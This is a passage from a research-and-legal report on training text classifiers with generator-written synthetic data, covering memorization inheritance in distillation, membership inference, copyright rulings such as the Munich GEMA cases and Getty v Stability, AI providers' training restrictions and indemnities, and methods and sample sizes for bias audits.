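Developers of classifiers normally have only the generator's finished text, so the relevant case is a student trained on written output, which Borkar and colleagues also tested. They gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the next 206, and trained a fresh student on that text. The student's overall memorization rate was again 0.07%, but it inherited 50 of the 1,955 teacher-specific passages, 2.7 times as many as the student trained on probabilities.

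When a teacher recites a memorized passage, the passage itself becomes training text, and the student then learns each of its tokens as the only right answer. Probabilities blur the passage. Borkar and colleagues also softened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature of 2, which amounts to taking the square root of each and rescaling. If the teacher gives one token 90% and another 10%, the student's target becomes

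$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9}}{\sqrt{0.9}+\sqrt{0.1}} = 0.75$$

for the first and 0.25 for the second. Part of the factor of 2.7 may therefore depend on this setting. It is also unclear why the student memorized 50 passages that the baseline, which had trained on the same words, did not. Possibly the teacher's text is more predictable overall, which leaves a small model more capacity for the odd hard passage.

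Counting only inherited passages understates a developer's exposure. The count excludes passages that the baseline also memorized, which correctly isolates the teacher's influence. But a developer's classifier never trains on the originals, so any copied passage it retains from its synthetic text came through the generator, even if the passage was easy to memorize. In the main experiment, the teacher had memorized 3,327 passages, all of which must have appeared in its written output because the researchers prompted it the same way as in the test. The student trained on that output memorized 723 of them (22%), and the student trained on probabilities memorized 694 (21%). The two methods therefore differ proportionally much less in total than the inherited counts of 50 and 18 suggest.

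A simple classifier identified every passage that the student went on to memorize, with a precision of 99.4%, using only the passage's compressibility and how easily the teacher could predict it. However, a quarter of the passages in the test set were memorized. Among a million passages with 706 memorized ones, the same false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flagged passages would be real cases. Discarding all the flagged passages would still remove less than 0.3% of the data. When the researchers removed the 706 passages and trained the student again, it memorized only four new ones. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, however, which commercial providers may not offer.

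### Translation models and a small instruction dataset

A study of machine translation is less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained teacher models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages. Each teacher then translated the source sentences from its training data, and a smaller student model learned from these translations. A baseline model of the student's size learned from the original translations.

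The students reproduced original translations word for word 3.4% more often than the baselines did. For English to German, for example, the rates were 11.1% and 10.7%. Many of these matches may simply be correct translations of short sentences, so the researchers also measured *extractive memorization*, in which the model produces the complete original translation after receiving at most three-quarters of the source sentence. In one case, a student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from a Polish phrase that broke off before the mention of football. Among the reproduced sentences, extractive memorization was 57% more common for students than for baselines, even though only 18.4% of the original translations, on average, had reached the students through their teachers.

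Both studies found that students memorize less than their teachers, but they disagree on whether students memorize less than the baseline. Training on written output cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Borkar and colleagues' student trained on written output also stayed well below its baseline. The tasks also differ greatly, because a translation model receives most of a sentence and only has to complete something short. The 50-token test is more relevant to copyright, since a memorized team name is not a protected passage. The translation results still show that distillation does not always reduce memorization.

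Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, reports much higher rates on a much smaller dataset. He fine-tuned a teacher, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 instruction-response pairs, then trained smaller GPT-2 models in several ways. A response counted as memorized if the model reproduced it exactly when given the instruction. The teacher memorized 65.4% of the responses.

| Student's parameters | Trained on original responses | On teacher's probabilities | On teacher's written responses |
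|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| About 350 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% |

Distillation reduced memorization for students of every size. Training on written output led to more memorization than training on probabilities only for the smallest student, and to clearly less for the largest, so the greater risk that Borkar and colleagues attribute to written output may not be general. Singh used one dataset and old models, but the dataset's size makes his results useful because synthetic training sets often have around 10,000 examples. Models tend to memorize more of a small dataset than of a large one when they train on it repeatedly.

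His smallest student is also about as large as a standard BERT model. It memorized 12.9% of the responses, against the teacher's 65.4%, so it memorized at most a fifth of the responses the teacher had memorized. That is close to the 22% in Borkar and colleagues' experiment, despite the very different data.

### When the student never trains on the original data

In most of these experiments, the student had some contact with the original dataset. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities saw the original passages, and those trained on the teacher's written output still received openings, source sentences or instructions from the originals. By contrast, a prompt asking a generator for 500 angry customer letters does not include the opening lines of the generator's own training texts.

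Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025; not the *PersonaHate* team) separated the two more cleanly in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split the instruction dataset Singh used into halves, trained teachers on one half, and trained students on the other with the teachers' help. They then ran *membership inference*, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. A typical version relies on models usually predicting their training texts better than similar new ones. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

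The best test reached an AUC of 0.98 on the GPT-2 teacher. On the students, the average AUC over all tests and training methods was 0.61 for the largest and 0.58 for the smallest, which has 124 million parameters. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of other texts, the tests on the smallest student identified an average of 6.4% of the teacher's private texts, compared with 5% for guessing. Students from another model family, OPT, leaked more, and the best tests on the largest OPT student had AUCs above 0.80.

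Training on written output was again riskier by some measures. In the OPT family, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tests identified two-thirds more private texts from students trained on written output than from the other students. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to private sentences that the teacher repeated in its output. They also report that for 11.35% of the samples, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes every tie, whether both models reproduced 30 tokens or three.

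*The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested whether someone who sees only synthetic text can tell which records its generator was trained on. The researchers fine-tuned a generator on real records and had it write synthetic text for classification datasets. They report an AUC of up to 0.77 for identifying the training records, although the synthetic text shared only very short strings with them. A plagiarism check could therefore find nothing in a dataset that still reveals information about its sources. The signal disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the generator with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record.

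The researchers also trained RoBERTa classifiers on the synthetic text, but they did this to check whether the text was useful and did not test the classifiers for such traces. The records came from the generator's fine-tuning data. A passage from a commercial model's vast pretraining data would usually leave a fainter trace, unless it occurred there many times.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported in 2026 that fine-tuning large models on synthetic text produced almost no recall of copyrighted books.

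### What a classifier can retain and reveal

A classifier cannot reproduce a memorized passage, and its training does little to make it store one. A generative student is trained to predict every token of a copied passage, but a classifier is trained to predict only the passage's label, so its training loss does not depend on whether it could continue the passage.

Traces of the training text can still remain, because each update to the weights depends on its words. They are likely to be strongest where general patterns do not predict the label, so mislabelled examples, which are common when labels come from prompts, may leave the clearest traces. If a generator is asked for an angry review but writes a cheerful one, the classifier can fit the wrong label only by learning something specific to that text, though one unusual word may be enough to distinguish it.

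In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) planted sentences in a classifier's training data, then tried to use the probabilities it gave each label to recover words missing from those sentences. They succeeded "to some extent" and suggest using the method to audit for unauthorized use of personal data.

Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, tried an easier task. With full access to the weights of a BERT classifier, they tried to recover a single missing word from planted sentences of about five words, ranking candidate words by how likely each was to fill the gap. After a classifier had trained on 10,000 restaurant and business reviews in which the sentence occurred five times, the right word's average rank was between 13th and 2,424th, depending on the sentence. A hundred repetitions moved some words close to the top, but "internship"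 still ranked 4,697th. Some of the successes had little to do with the classifier's training, since the original BERT ranked "move" tenth for its gap before training on the planted sentence.

Recovery became much easier when several planted sentences differed in only one word and carried different labels. This fits the argument about wrong labels, since the classifier could distinguish those sentences only by that word.

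By contrast, *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) reports faithful reconstructions of private training texts from transformer classifiers. Its method uses a language model and outside text from the same field to write fluent candidates, then adjusts them according to the classifier's responses. Some of the resemblance may come from the language model and the outside text, because reviews of similar businesses look alike anyway, but the result is still a reason not to call reconstruction impossible.

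A model's weights reveal more about its training data as a whole than about any passage in it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a GPT-2 model's weights before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 news items in four categories. Using only the two sets of weights, they chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages that would have changed the model in a similar way. A model trained on those passages classified news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. But by the researchers' measure of similarity, the chosen passages were hardly closer to the real news items than random ones. *WARP* (2026) likewise recovers the mix of subject areas in a model's fine-tuning data from its weights, but neither method reconstructs the original sentences.

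A rights holder would more plausibly try membership inference, for example by checking whether a classifier is unusually confident about a particular passage. This is difficult when the training text is synthetic. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that membership tests on language models tend to mistake machine-written text for training data, even when a different model wrote it. If the same is true of classifiers, an auditor who compares suspected synthetic examples with human writing could wrongly conclude that the classifier trained on those examples. To reduce this risk, the comparison texts should come from the same generator and prompts. Even then, a positive result would show only that the classifier trained on the passage, not whether the generator supplied it.

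### From generative students to classifiers

Barmina and colleagues' copying rates imply that roughly 40 to 90 texts in a set of 10,000 would contain a 50-token match. If a generative student memorized 22% of those passages, the rate Borkar and colleagues found for their student, it could recite about 9 to 20 of them. The copying rates come from base models, and commercial generators may copy less.

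A BERT-type classifier should retain far less than this, partly because its training targets are labels. In the 50-token experiments, the teacher and student also came from the same model family. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on identical data, no two families memorized any of the same passages, so passages that a commercial model memorizes easily may be hard for a BERT-type model to memorize. The classifier's small size should also reduce memorization, since smaller students memorized less in nearly every comparison.

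The classifier would have more chances to retain a passage if the generator repeatedly produced it and the classifier trained for many rounds on a small dataset.

None of these researchers trained an encoder on generated text that contained known copied passages and then looked for those passages in the encoder. The closest evidence, from Elmahdy and Salem, suggests that someone with the full weights would struggle to recover a single word of a sentence that appeared a few times in the training data. The encoder is more likely to retain a faint statistical trace of a passage than readable text. It is up to the courts to decide whether text held in a model's weights is a copy.

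## Court rulings and provider contracts

A protected passage in synthetic text can be copied at several stages. The generator outputs the passage, the developer saves it, a training program reads it, and the classifier's weights may keep some trace of it. The developer may then share the dataset or the classifier. Copyright law treats these acts separately, so permission for one does not automatically cover another.

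The developer's contract with the generator's provider is separate from copyright law. Training a rival chatbot on the generator's output can break the contract even if the output is entirely original and infringes no author's copyright. A developer who uses the service exactly as the provider intended may still infringe copyright by unknowingly storing output that contains a page of a novel.

No court appears to have ruled on a model trained on another model's output. Most existing rulings concern systems that generate text, images or music, so applying them to classifiers requires some inference.

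### The generator emits a passage

The most detailed ruling on this step comes from Germany. GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Munich regional court, LG München I, decided the case in November 2025. The official text is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA's lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. They had turned off web search for the custom chatbots they used. The answers contained altered but clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics.

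OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show that this was possible, it gave the chatbot 13 small riddles whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that a user can control the output this way, but found that GEMA's questions were nothing like the riddles. It held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

A request for 500 angry customer letters does not steer the generator toward any particular work, so on the Munich court's reasoning, the provider would be responsible for a copied passage in the reply. The developer may still be liable too, because saving the reply makes another copy. In Germany and the United States, a person can infringe copyright without knowing that a passage is protected, although their lack of knowledge may affect the damages.

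The two best-known American rulings on language models, both from June 2025, do not settle who is responsible for copied output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup said that such outputs would have made it a different case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Llama produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when given prompts designed to extract training text.

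### The developer stores the text and trains on it

Both American rulings depended on *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library from millions of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion before an appeals court could review the fair use ruling.

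Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court also found fair use, but for different reasons. He considered Meta's downloading of pirated books together with the training it was for. Meta won because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought many other developers would lose because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory Alsup had rejected.

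The developer of a classifier has a better argument on market harm than either company, because a classifier produces no text that could compete with a novel. The US Copyright Office makes a similar point in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, which does not bind courts. The Office considers training most transformative (furthest in purpose from the original work) when the model is used for research or is confined to a task that does not substitute for the work. One of its examples is content moderation, a common use of classifiers.

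*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025) is the closest case to copying through an intermediary. Ross paid a contractor for about 25,000 memos of legal questions and answers to train the legal search engine it was building. The contractor's lawyers had based the memos on headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. Ross's tool did not generate text, but it competed with Westlaw. The Third Circuit appeals court agreed in June 2025 to review the ruling.

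The comparison with synthetic text is imperfect because people wrote the memos with the headnotes in front of them, whereas a generator emits passages that nobody asked for. Still, using an intermediary did not protect Ross. The case also suggests that whether a tool competes with the copied work matters more than whether it generates text. A filter for abusive messages does not compete with a memorized novel. Copying passages from a legal publisher's index would be more serious if the classifier sorted court opinions by topic, because it could compete with that index.

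It is unclear whether a court would treat stored synthetic text more like the books Anthropic bought or the ones it pirated. The developer pays for the generator's output rather than taking it from a pirate site. But the provider may have no right to supply a passage that the generator memorized, so paying for that passage differs from buying a book from a shop.

German law has no general fair use doctrine, so a developer needs a specific exception. One allows people to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not reserved that use. LG München I held that this exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not the copies that training leaves in a model. GEMA publishes a reservation on its website. A developer who receives a lyric in a generator's output sees no such notice, and the court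 did not address whether receiving a lyric this way counts as lawful access.

British law on training remains largely untested. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

### Whether a model's weights contain a copy

The High Court in London decided the rest of the Getty case on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling. The courts reached opposite conclusions about the models before them, but they considered different evidence and legal questions.

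Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work through which people can perceive the work, directly or indirectly. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) applied this definition in two steps.

1. The lyrics were fixed in the model. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them, and the lyrics were too long and complex for their appearance in the answers to be a coincidence. The court did not require GEMA to find them at a particular place in the weights. It considered it irrelevant that the model stores only probabilities, and compared this to an MP3 file, which stores music in compressed form and loses some detail.
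2. People could perceive the lyrics indirectly, by asking the chatbot for them. A vinyl record likewise needs a player before anyone can hear the music.

In London, Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were an "infringing copy" because creating them in the UK would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the "infringing copy" argument, holding that an infringing copy must be a copy and that these weights did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal.

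The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article for a journalists' union branch, describes the later Munich ruling on Suno as directly contradicting the London one. The conflict may be narrower, because the Munich court had outputs that matched the works, while the London court considered a model that, on the evidence presented, held no copies. The London court did not address what would follow if a claimant showed that a language model could reproduce a protected text.

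American courts can reach a third result, that training is lawful even if the weights contain copies. Alsup assumed, without deciding, that Claude's weights held compressed copies of the authors' books, and still ruled that the training was fair use. According to the Copyright Office's report, whether weights infringe depends first on whether the model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression. Fair use may then excuse the copying. A finding that the weights contain a copy is much more damaging in Germany, because a developer who cannot rely on a specific exception has no general fair use defense.

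### The Suno ruling and the appeals

The same Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026 against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs. In its judgment, LG München I (2026) prohibits four separate acts involving six pieces of music:

- copying them in the United States to train the model,
- storing them in Germany in the model's parameters,
- communicating them to the public by offering the model or an application that uses it,
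- reproducing altered versions of them in the output and making those versions available.

GEMA's evidence was weaker in one respect than in the OpenAI case. Its staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and 124 times for another. GEMA says it then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. It still won on all six pieces, which suggests that a model need not reproduce a work reliably for this court to find a copy in it.

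The court also applied American law to the training. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the court found no fair use. Suno had taken songs from YouTube by bypassing a download block, and the Freelance article says that the lack of lawful access counted against the company. A German court's reading of fair use does not bind American judges. The facts also differ greatly from those of a developer who pays for text and trains a spam filter on it.

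Neither Munich ruling was final as of the latest reports. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported on 19 August 2026 that the appeal was still pending. The law firm CMS describes the Suno judgment as not yet final. A related Hungarian case, C-250/25, was before the EU's Court of Justice when the Munich court ruled against OpenAI. The European Audiovisual Observatory expected the Hungarian case to clarify some of the same questions of interpretation.

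*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, objects that the Munich court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus to conclude that the model itself is a copy. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because short matches can arise by coincidence, as Barmina and colleagues found when they searched for sentences that were not in the training data.

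### Applying the Munich test to a classifier

A classifier trained on a copied lyric would probably not contain a copy under the Munich court's test. The court relied on comparing the lyrics with the chatbot's answers to simple questions, and a classifier outputs only a label or a score. Elmahdy and Salem's attempt to recover single words from a BERT classifier's weights looks more like OpenAI's riddles than like a request for the lyrics.

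This conclusion has a weak point, because the court said that simple prompts are a way to prove memorization but not a condition for it. The court also mentioned statistical measures of how certain a model is about a text, and a rights holder could try to use similar evidence against a classifier. But a classifier's unusual confidence about a passage's label would not let a person perceive the passage.

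If someone recovered a long passage from a BERT-type classifier, it might come from the model's earlier training rather than from the synthetic text used to fine-tune it. The original BERT learned to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. To connect the passage with the synthetic text, a claimant would also have to test the model from before fine-tuning.

A developer who runs the generator on its own servers may face more legal risk from the generator than from the classifier. Under the Munich court's reasoning, storing a generator that has memorized protected works is itself copying. This would apply to a company that downloads such a generator to a server in Germany, even if it discards all the synthetic text, but not to a company that only sends prompts to a provider's servers, because it does not store the weights. Using small generators trained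 only on public domain text, as Halterman suggests, would reduce both this risk and the risk of copied output.

### Sharing the dataset or the classifier

Publishing the synthetic dataset carries the most copyright risk. Anyone who downloads it can read any copied passage in it, so a court would not have to decide whether the model's weights contain a copy. A fair use argument based on training is also weaker, because the developer has given the passage itself to the public. Judge Chhabria's ruling on training left open the authors' separate claim that Meta had distributed their books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

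The copyright risk conflicts with Halterman's advice to publish synthetic training data for reproducibility. Researchers can publish the prompts, the generator's version and the sampling settings without the generated text, but these allow only approximate replication, especially after the vendor has retired the model.

Under both the Suno and Getty rulings, the legal risk of releasing a classifier depends mainly on whether its weights contain copies of protected works. The court prohibited offering Suno's model because it found that the model contained the songs. In Getty's case, the London judge accepted that something intangible, such as downloadable software, can be an infringing copy under British law, but this did not help Getty because the model's weights held none of its works. There is less agreement about what counts as proof that weights contain a copy.

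### OpenAI's rules on training with its output

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models or their output to produce training material for models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". The rule covers generated examples, labels, scores and rankings, as well as the use of an OpenAI model to select, filter or check training data. It therefore applies even when another company's model writes the examples and an OpenAI model only labels or screens them. It also applies to people who prepare such material for someone else without training a model themselves.

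The policy leaves in place any use that a customer's agreement expressly permits, including the "Permitted Exception". This exception is older than the name. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already allowed customers to develop classifiers from output as long as they did not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI defines the Permitted Exception as two uses of output:

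- developing models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", on the same condition about third parties,
- fine-tuning or customizing models through OpenAI's own services.

OpenAI uses the same definition, word for word, in a 2026 version of the agreement for US government customers. The general agreement, dated 1 January 2026, very probably contains it too, since versions from before and after that date do. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the general agreement, had recorded no changes to it up to 21 October.

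The exception clearly covers a company that trains a classifier to sort its own support tickets. It probably also covers a platform that runs a filter on its users' messages, because the users never receive the model. It does not cover an open release. It also does not appear to cover selling access to the classifier, even if the seller keeps the weights, because the model is then commercially available to third parties. Roblox's openly released classifier would not qualify if the undisclosed model that generated its training text were an OpenAI model.

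A classifier outside the exception may still be allowed. The 2025 agreement bans only the use of output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", and the new policy bans using it for models intended as alternatives or substitutes. It is debatable whether a narrow classifier fits either description.

OpenAI could argue that it does. Developers often train a small classifier to avoid paying for a large model. Halterman's populism classifier replaced paid calls to a commercial model, so it was a substitute in the ordinary sense. The exception also suggests that OpenAI thought the ban might otherwise cover classifiers.

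However, the policy's stated reason for the rule is that training on output can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that go with them. That is a concern with a general chatbot but hardly with a model that only labels sentences as populist or not, so the narrower reading of the rule seems more natural for a specialized research classifier. A moderation filter sold to other companies is a harder case because OpenAI offers moderation tools itself, and developers of such a filter should get written permission.

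The exception allows a customer to develop a classifier but does not mention publishing the training text. The new policy forbids supplying material for substitute models, even if the supplier does not train a model. A researcher who posts 5,000 synthetic sentences to support a paper does not intend them for such a model, but someone else could use them to train one. The policy does not specify how much the researcher would have to know about that person's plans to violate it.

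Customers' contracts can also differ. The 2025 agreement takes priority over the usage policies if the two conflict, and a signed order form takes priority over both. Policy updates generally do not apply to order forms signed before OpenAI announced the change, so some large customers may still be under the earlier rules.

### What a breach of contract means

A customer who breaks the training restriction may lose access to the service and owe OpenAI damages. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI can seek indirect losses, such as lost profits, for breaches of this clause. The agreement normally caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Most disputes go to private arbitration, which may be one reason there is little public case law on such clauses.

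An author whose passage appears in the synthetic text has no claim under the provider's contract and has to rely on copyright, whatever the contract permits. As between OpenAI and the customer, the customer owns the output, but OpenAI transfers only the rights it has, "if any", so it cannot transfer a novelist's rights in a memorized page.

OpenAI's contract does not normally bind people who never agreed to it, such as someone who has no OpenAI account and downloads a published synthetic dataset. But if the dataset contains a protected passage, downloading it makes another copy of that passage, and copyright applies.

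The agreement forbids using output in a way that violates other people's rights, so using it to infringe copyright can also breach the contract.

### The copyright indemnity and its exclusions

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company promises to indemnify API customers if a third party claims that their use or distribution of output infringes its intellectual property. ChatGPT Enterprise customers have the same protection. This would be valuable to a developer whose dataset turned out to contain a copied story, but it has six exclusions. It does not apply where:

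1. the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed or was likely to,
2. the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features,
3. someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services that OpenAI did not provide,
4. the customer had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files that led to the output,
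5. the claim concerns trademarks and the use of output in trade,
6. the output comes from a third party's content offered through OpenAI.

The third exclusion could remove the protection from most classifier projects. Developers usually clean the generated text, split it into tokens and mix it with real documents. They then use it to train another company's model, such as a relative of BERT. Each of these steps could count as modifying the output or combining it with something OpenAI did not provide.

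OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not clearly limit the output exclusion to cases where the change caused the infringement. It excludes claims about the service itself only "to the extent" that they arise from a combination or modification, but it excludes claims about output "where" someone has modified or combined the output. A customer could still argue that the change must have caused the infringement, since removing a stray heading from a paragraph that the generator copied word for word does not make the paragraph infringing. But a developer should not count on the indemnity for training data without written confirmation from OpenAI.

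Under the first exclusion, a developer who finds a long match with a recent novel and keeps it in the dataset will have trouble claiming the indemnity, because the developer now knows about the match. Not checking offers only limited protection, because the exclusion also covers what the developer should have known. Putting real examples in the prompt often improves the classifier, but under the fourth exclusion, the indemnity does not cover output generated from examples the developer had no right to use.

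OpenAI's indemnity excludes everything it offers as a beta or preview, including preview models. The 2025 agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", which includes output. The Service terms take priority if the two conflict, so a customer protected by the output indemnity should not have to do this. But if an exclusion applies, as it does for preview models, OpenAI could ask the customer to pay.

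### Anthropic's and Google's terms

In 2025, Anthropic's and Google's terms had the same general aim as OpenAI's but no equivalent exception for classifiers. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Its usage policy also required Anthropic's permission to train an AI model on prompts and results from its services. Read literally, that requirement would apply to a spam filter used only inside one company.

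Google's additional terms for the Gemini API prohibited customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. The terms had no separate rule for classifiers, so a developer had to judge whether a particular classifier competed with Gemini. They were less restrictive than OpenAI's exception about openly releasing a sufficiently narrow classifier, but gave developers less certainty about using one internally.

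Anthropic and Google also offered to indemnify business customers against some copyright claims about output. Anthropic's indemnity excluded claims arising from a customer's modifications or from combining output with other technology. This exclusion raises the same difficulty for training data as OpenAI's third exclusion. Google's indemnity did not cover customers who deliberately used output to infringe someone's rights.

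Providers revise their terms often, and OpenAI gave only 30 days' notice of its November 2026 rules. A developer should save a dated copy of the terms that applied when the generator wrote the training text, along with any written permission. The developer should also record which provider's model wrote, labelled or filtered each part of the dataset, because a classifier built with models from several providers may be subject to several contracts.

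## Bias audits and corrections, and how well they work

A developer can look for bias in the synthetic text, in how the classifier's predictions change when a different group is named in a sentence, and in its errors on real documents. Counting mentions of each group in the text takes the least work and needs no trained model. Measuring errors on real documents takes the most work, because people have to label them, but it comes closest to showing how the classifier will behave in use.

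### Count groups and topics in each category

For each group $g$, the auditor finds the share of texts in each category that mention it. With two categories, toxic ($y=1$) and harmless ($y=0$), the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}_g = \frac{P(g \mid y=1)\,/\,[1-P(g \mid y=1)]}{P(g \mid y=0)\,/\,[1-P(g \mid y=0)]}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the group's name carries no information about the label. In the invented toxicity dataset, where the shares were 40% and 5%, the ratio was 12.7. The same count works for topics, countries and occupations. If a ratio is far from 1, the developer can generate more text for the category where the group is scarce, or start again with prompts that vary the group at random.

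Most auditors count mentions of groups with a word list, which is fast but error-prone. *TIDE* (2023) gives the example of "black", which can be a colour or a race. A list also misses groups that a text describes without naming, so reading a sample by hand is worthwhile.

Traits can pass between models through text that never mentions them. Counting cannot detect these traits, so the auditor also has to test the trained classifier.

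### Swap group names in test sentences

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) asks how a prediction would change if a comment referred to a different group. The auditor takes a sentence $x_i$, replaces the group's name to make $x_i'$, and runs the classifier on both. If $f$ is the classifier's score and $\hat{y}$ its label, two useful measures over $n$ pairs are

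$$\text{score change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\right], \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right].$$

The flip rate alone can miss a large effect. In the toxicity example, naming the group raised a festival announcement's score from 5% to 40%, but the label would not change at a 50% threshold. The sign of the score change also shows which group the classifier treats as more toxic. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged, so the auditor should look at the individual pairs too.

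This test needs no human labels if both versions of a sentence clearly deserve the same label, but sometimes they don't. For example, a joke that relies on a stereotype about one group can insult that group but make no sense about another. Using plainly harmless sentences avoids most of this problem. The test also covers only the words that the auditor swaps, so it would miss a classifier's reaction to a dialect or topic associated with a group.

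### Compare error rates on real text

For the third check, people label real documents and the auditor compares the classifier's errors between groups. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses:

$$\text{FPR}_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=0, g), \qquad \text{FNR}_g = P(\hat{y}=0 \mid y=1, g).$$

An auditor of an abuse filter needs both the gap in false positive rates between groups $a$ and $b$, $\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b$, and the gap in false negative rates, $\text{FNR}_a - \text{FNR}_b$. When a group's false positive rate is high, the filter removes many harmless posts about that group, and when its false negative rate is high, the filter lets through much of the abuse aimed at it. The auditor also has to decide whether "group" refers to the people a text mentions or the people who wrote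 it, because a filter can be fair in one sense and not in the other.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) compares both rates for comments that mention an identity and comments that do not. It also includes a test that needs no toxicity labels, using tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention identities. The researchers assumed that politicians do not post toxic tweets, so they counted every flagged tweet as a false positive. However, politicians' tweets are a poor sample of what ordinary users write.

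Error rates also depend on the classification threshold, so the gap between groups can be small at a threshold of 50% and large at 30%. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that compare the groups' whole score distributions instead. It also introduces a large test set of online comments in which crowd workers marked references to identities.

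Synthetic test text is a poor substitute for real documents because it can share the skew of the training text. If the generator mentioned a group almost only in toxic comments, a test set from it would contain few of the harmless comments about that group that would reveal the classifier's bias. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), a theoretical study of adding synthetic examples for particular groups and labels, measures the gap on the real distribution, whatever the classifier was trained on.

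General performance scores cannot replace a comparison between demographic groups. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained language models on synthetic biographies, and differences between groups grew even when the models became better at predicting text. These were text-generating models rather than classifiers.

### How many labelled texts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has 200 harmless texts about each of two groups, and the filter wrongly flags 20 from one set and 30 from the other. The false positive rates are 10% and 15%. The 95% interval for the gap is

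$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.065,$$

or from −1.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The audit cannot establish a difference. It also cannot rule out a gap of 10 points, so "no significant difference" would be a misleading summary of it.

With about 335 texts per group, an observed gap of 5 points would just exclude zero. But if the true gap is 5 points, chance will make the observed gap smaller in about half of all audits. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard approximation for the number of texts per group:

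$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2,$$

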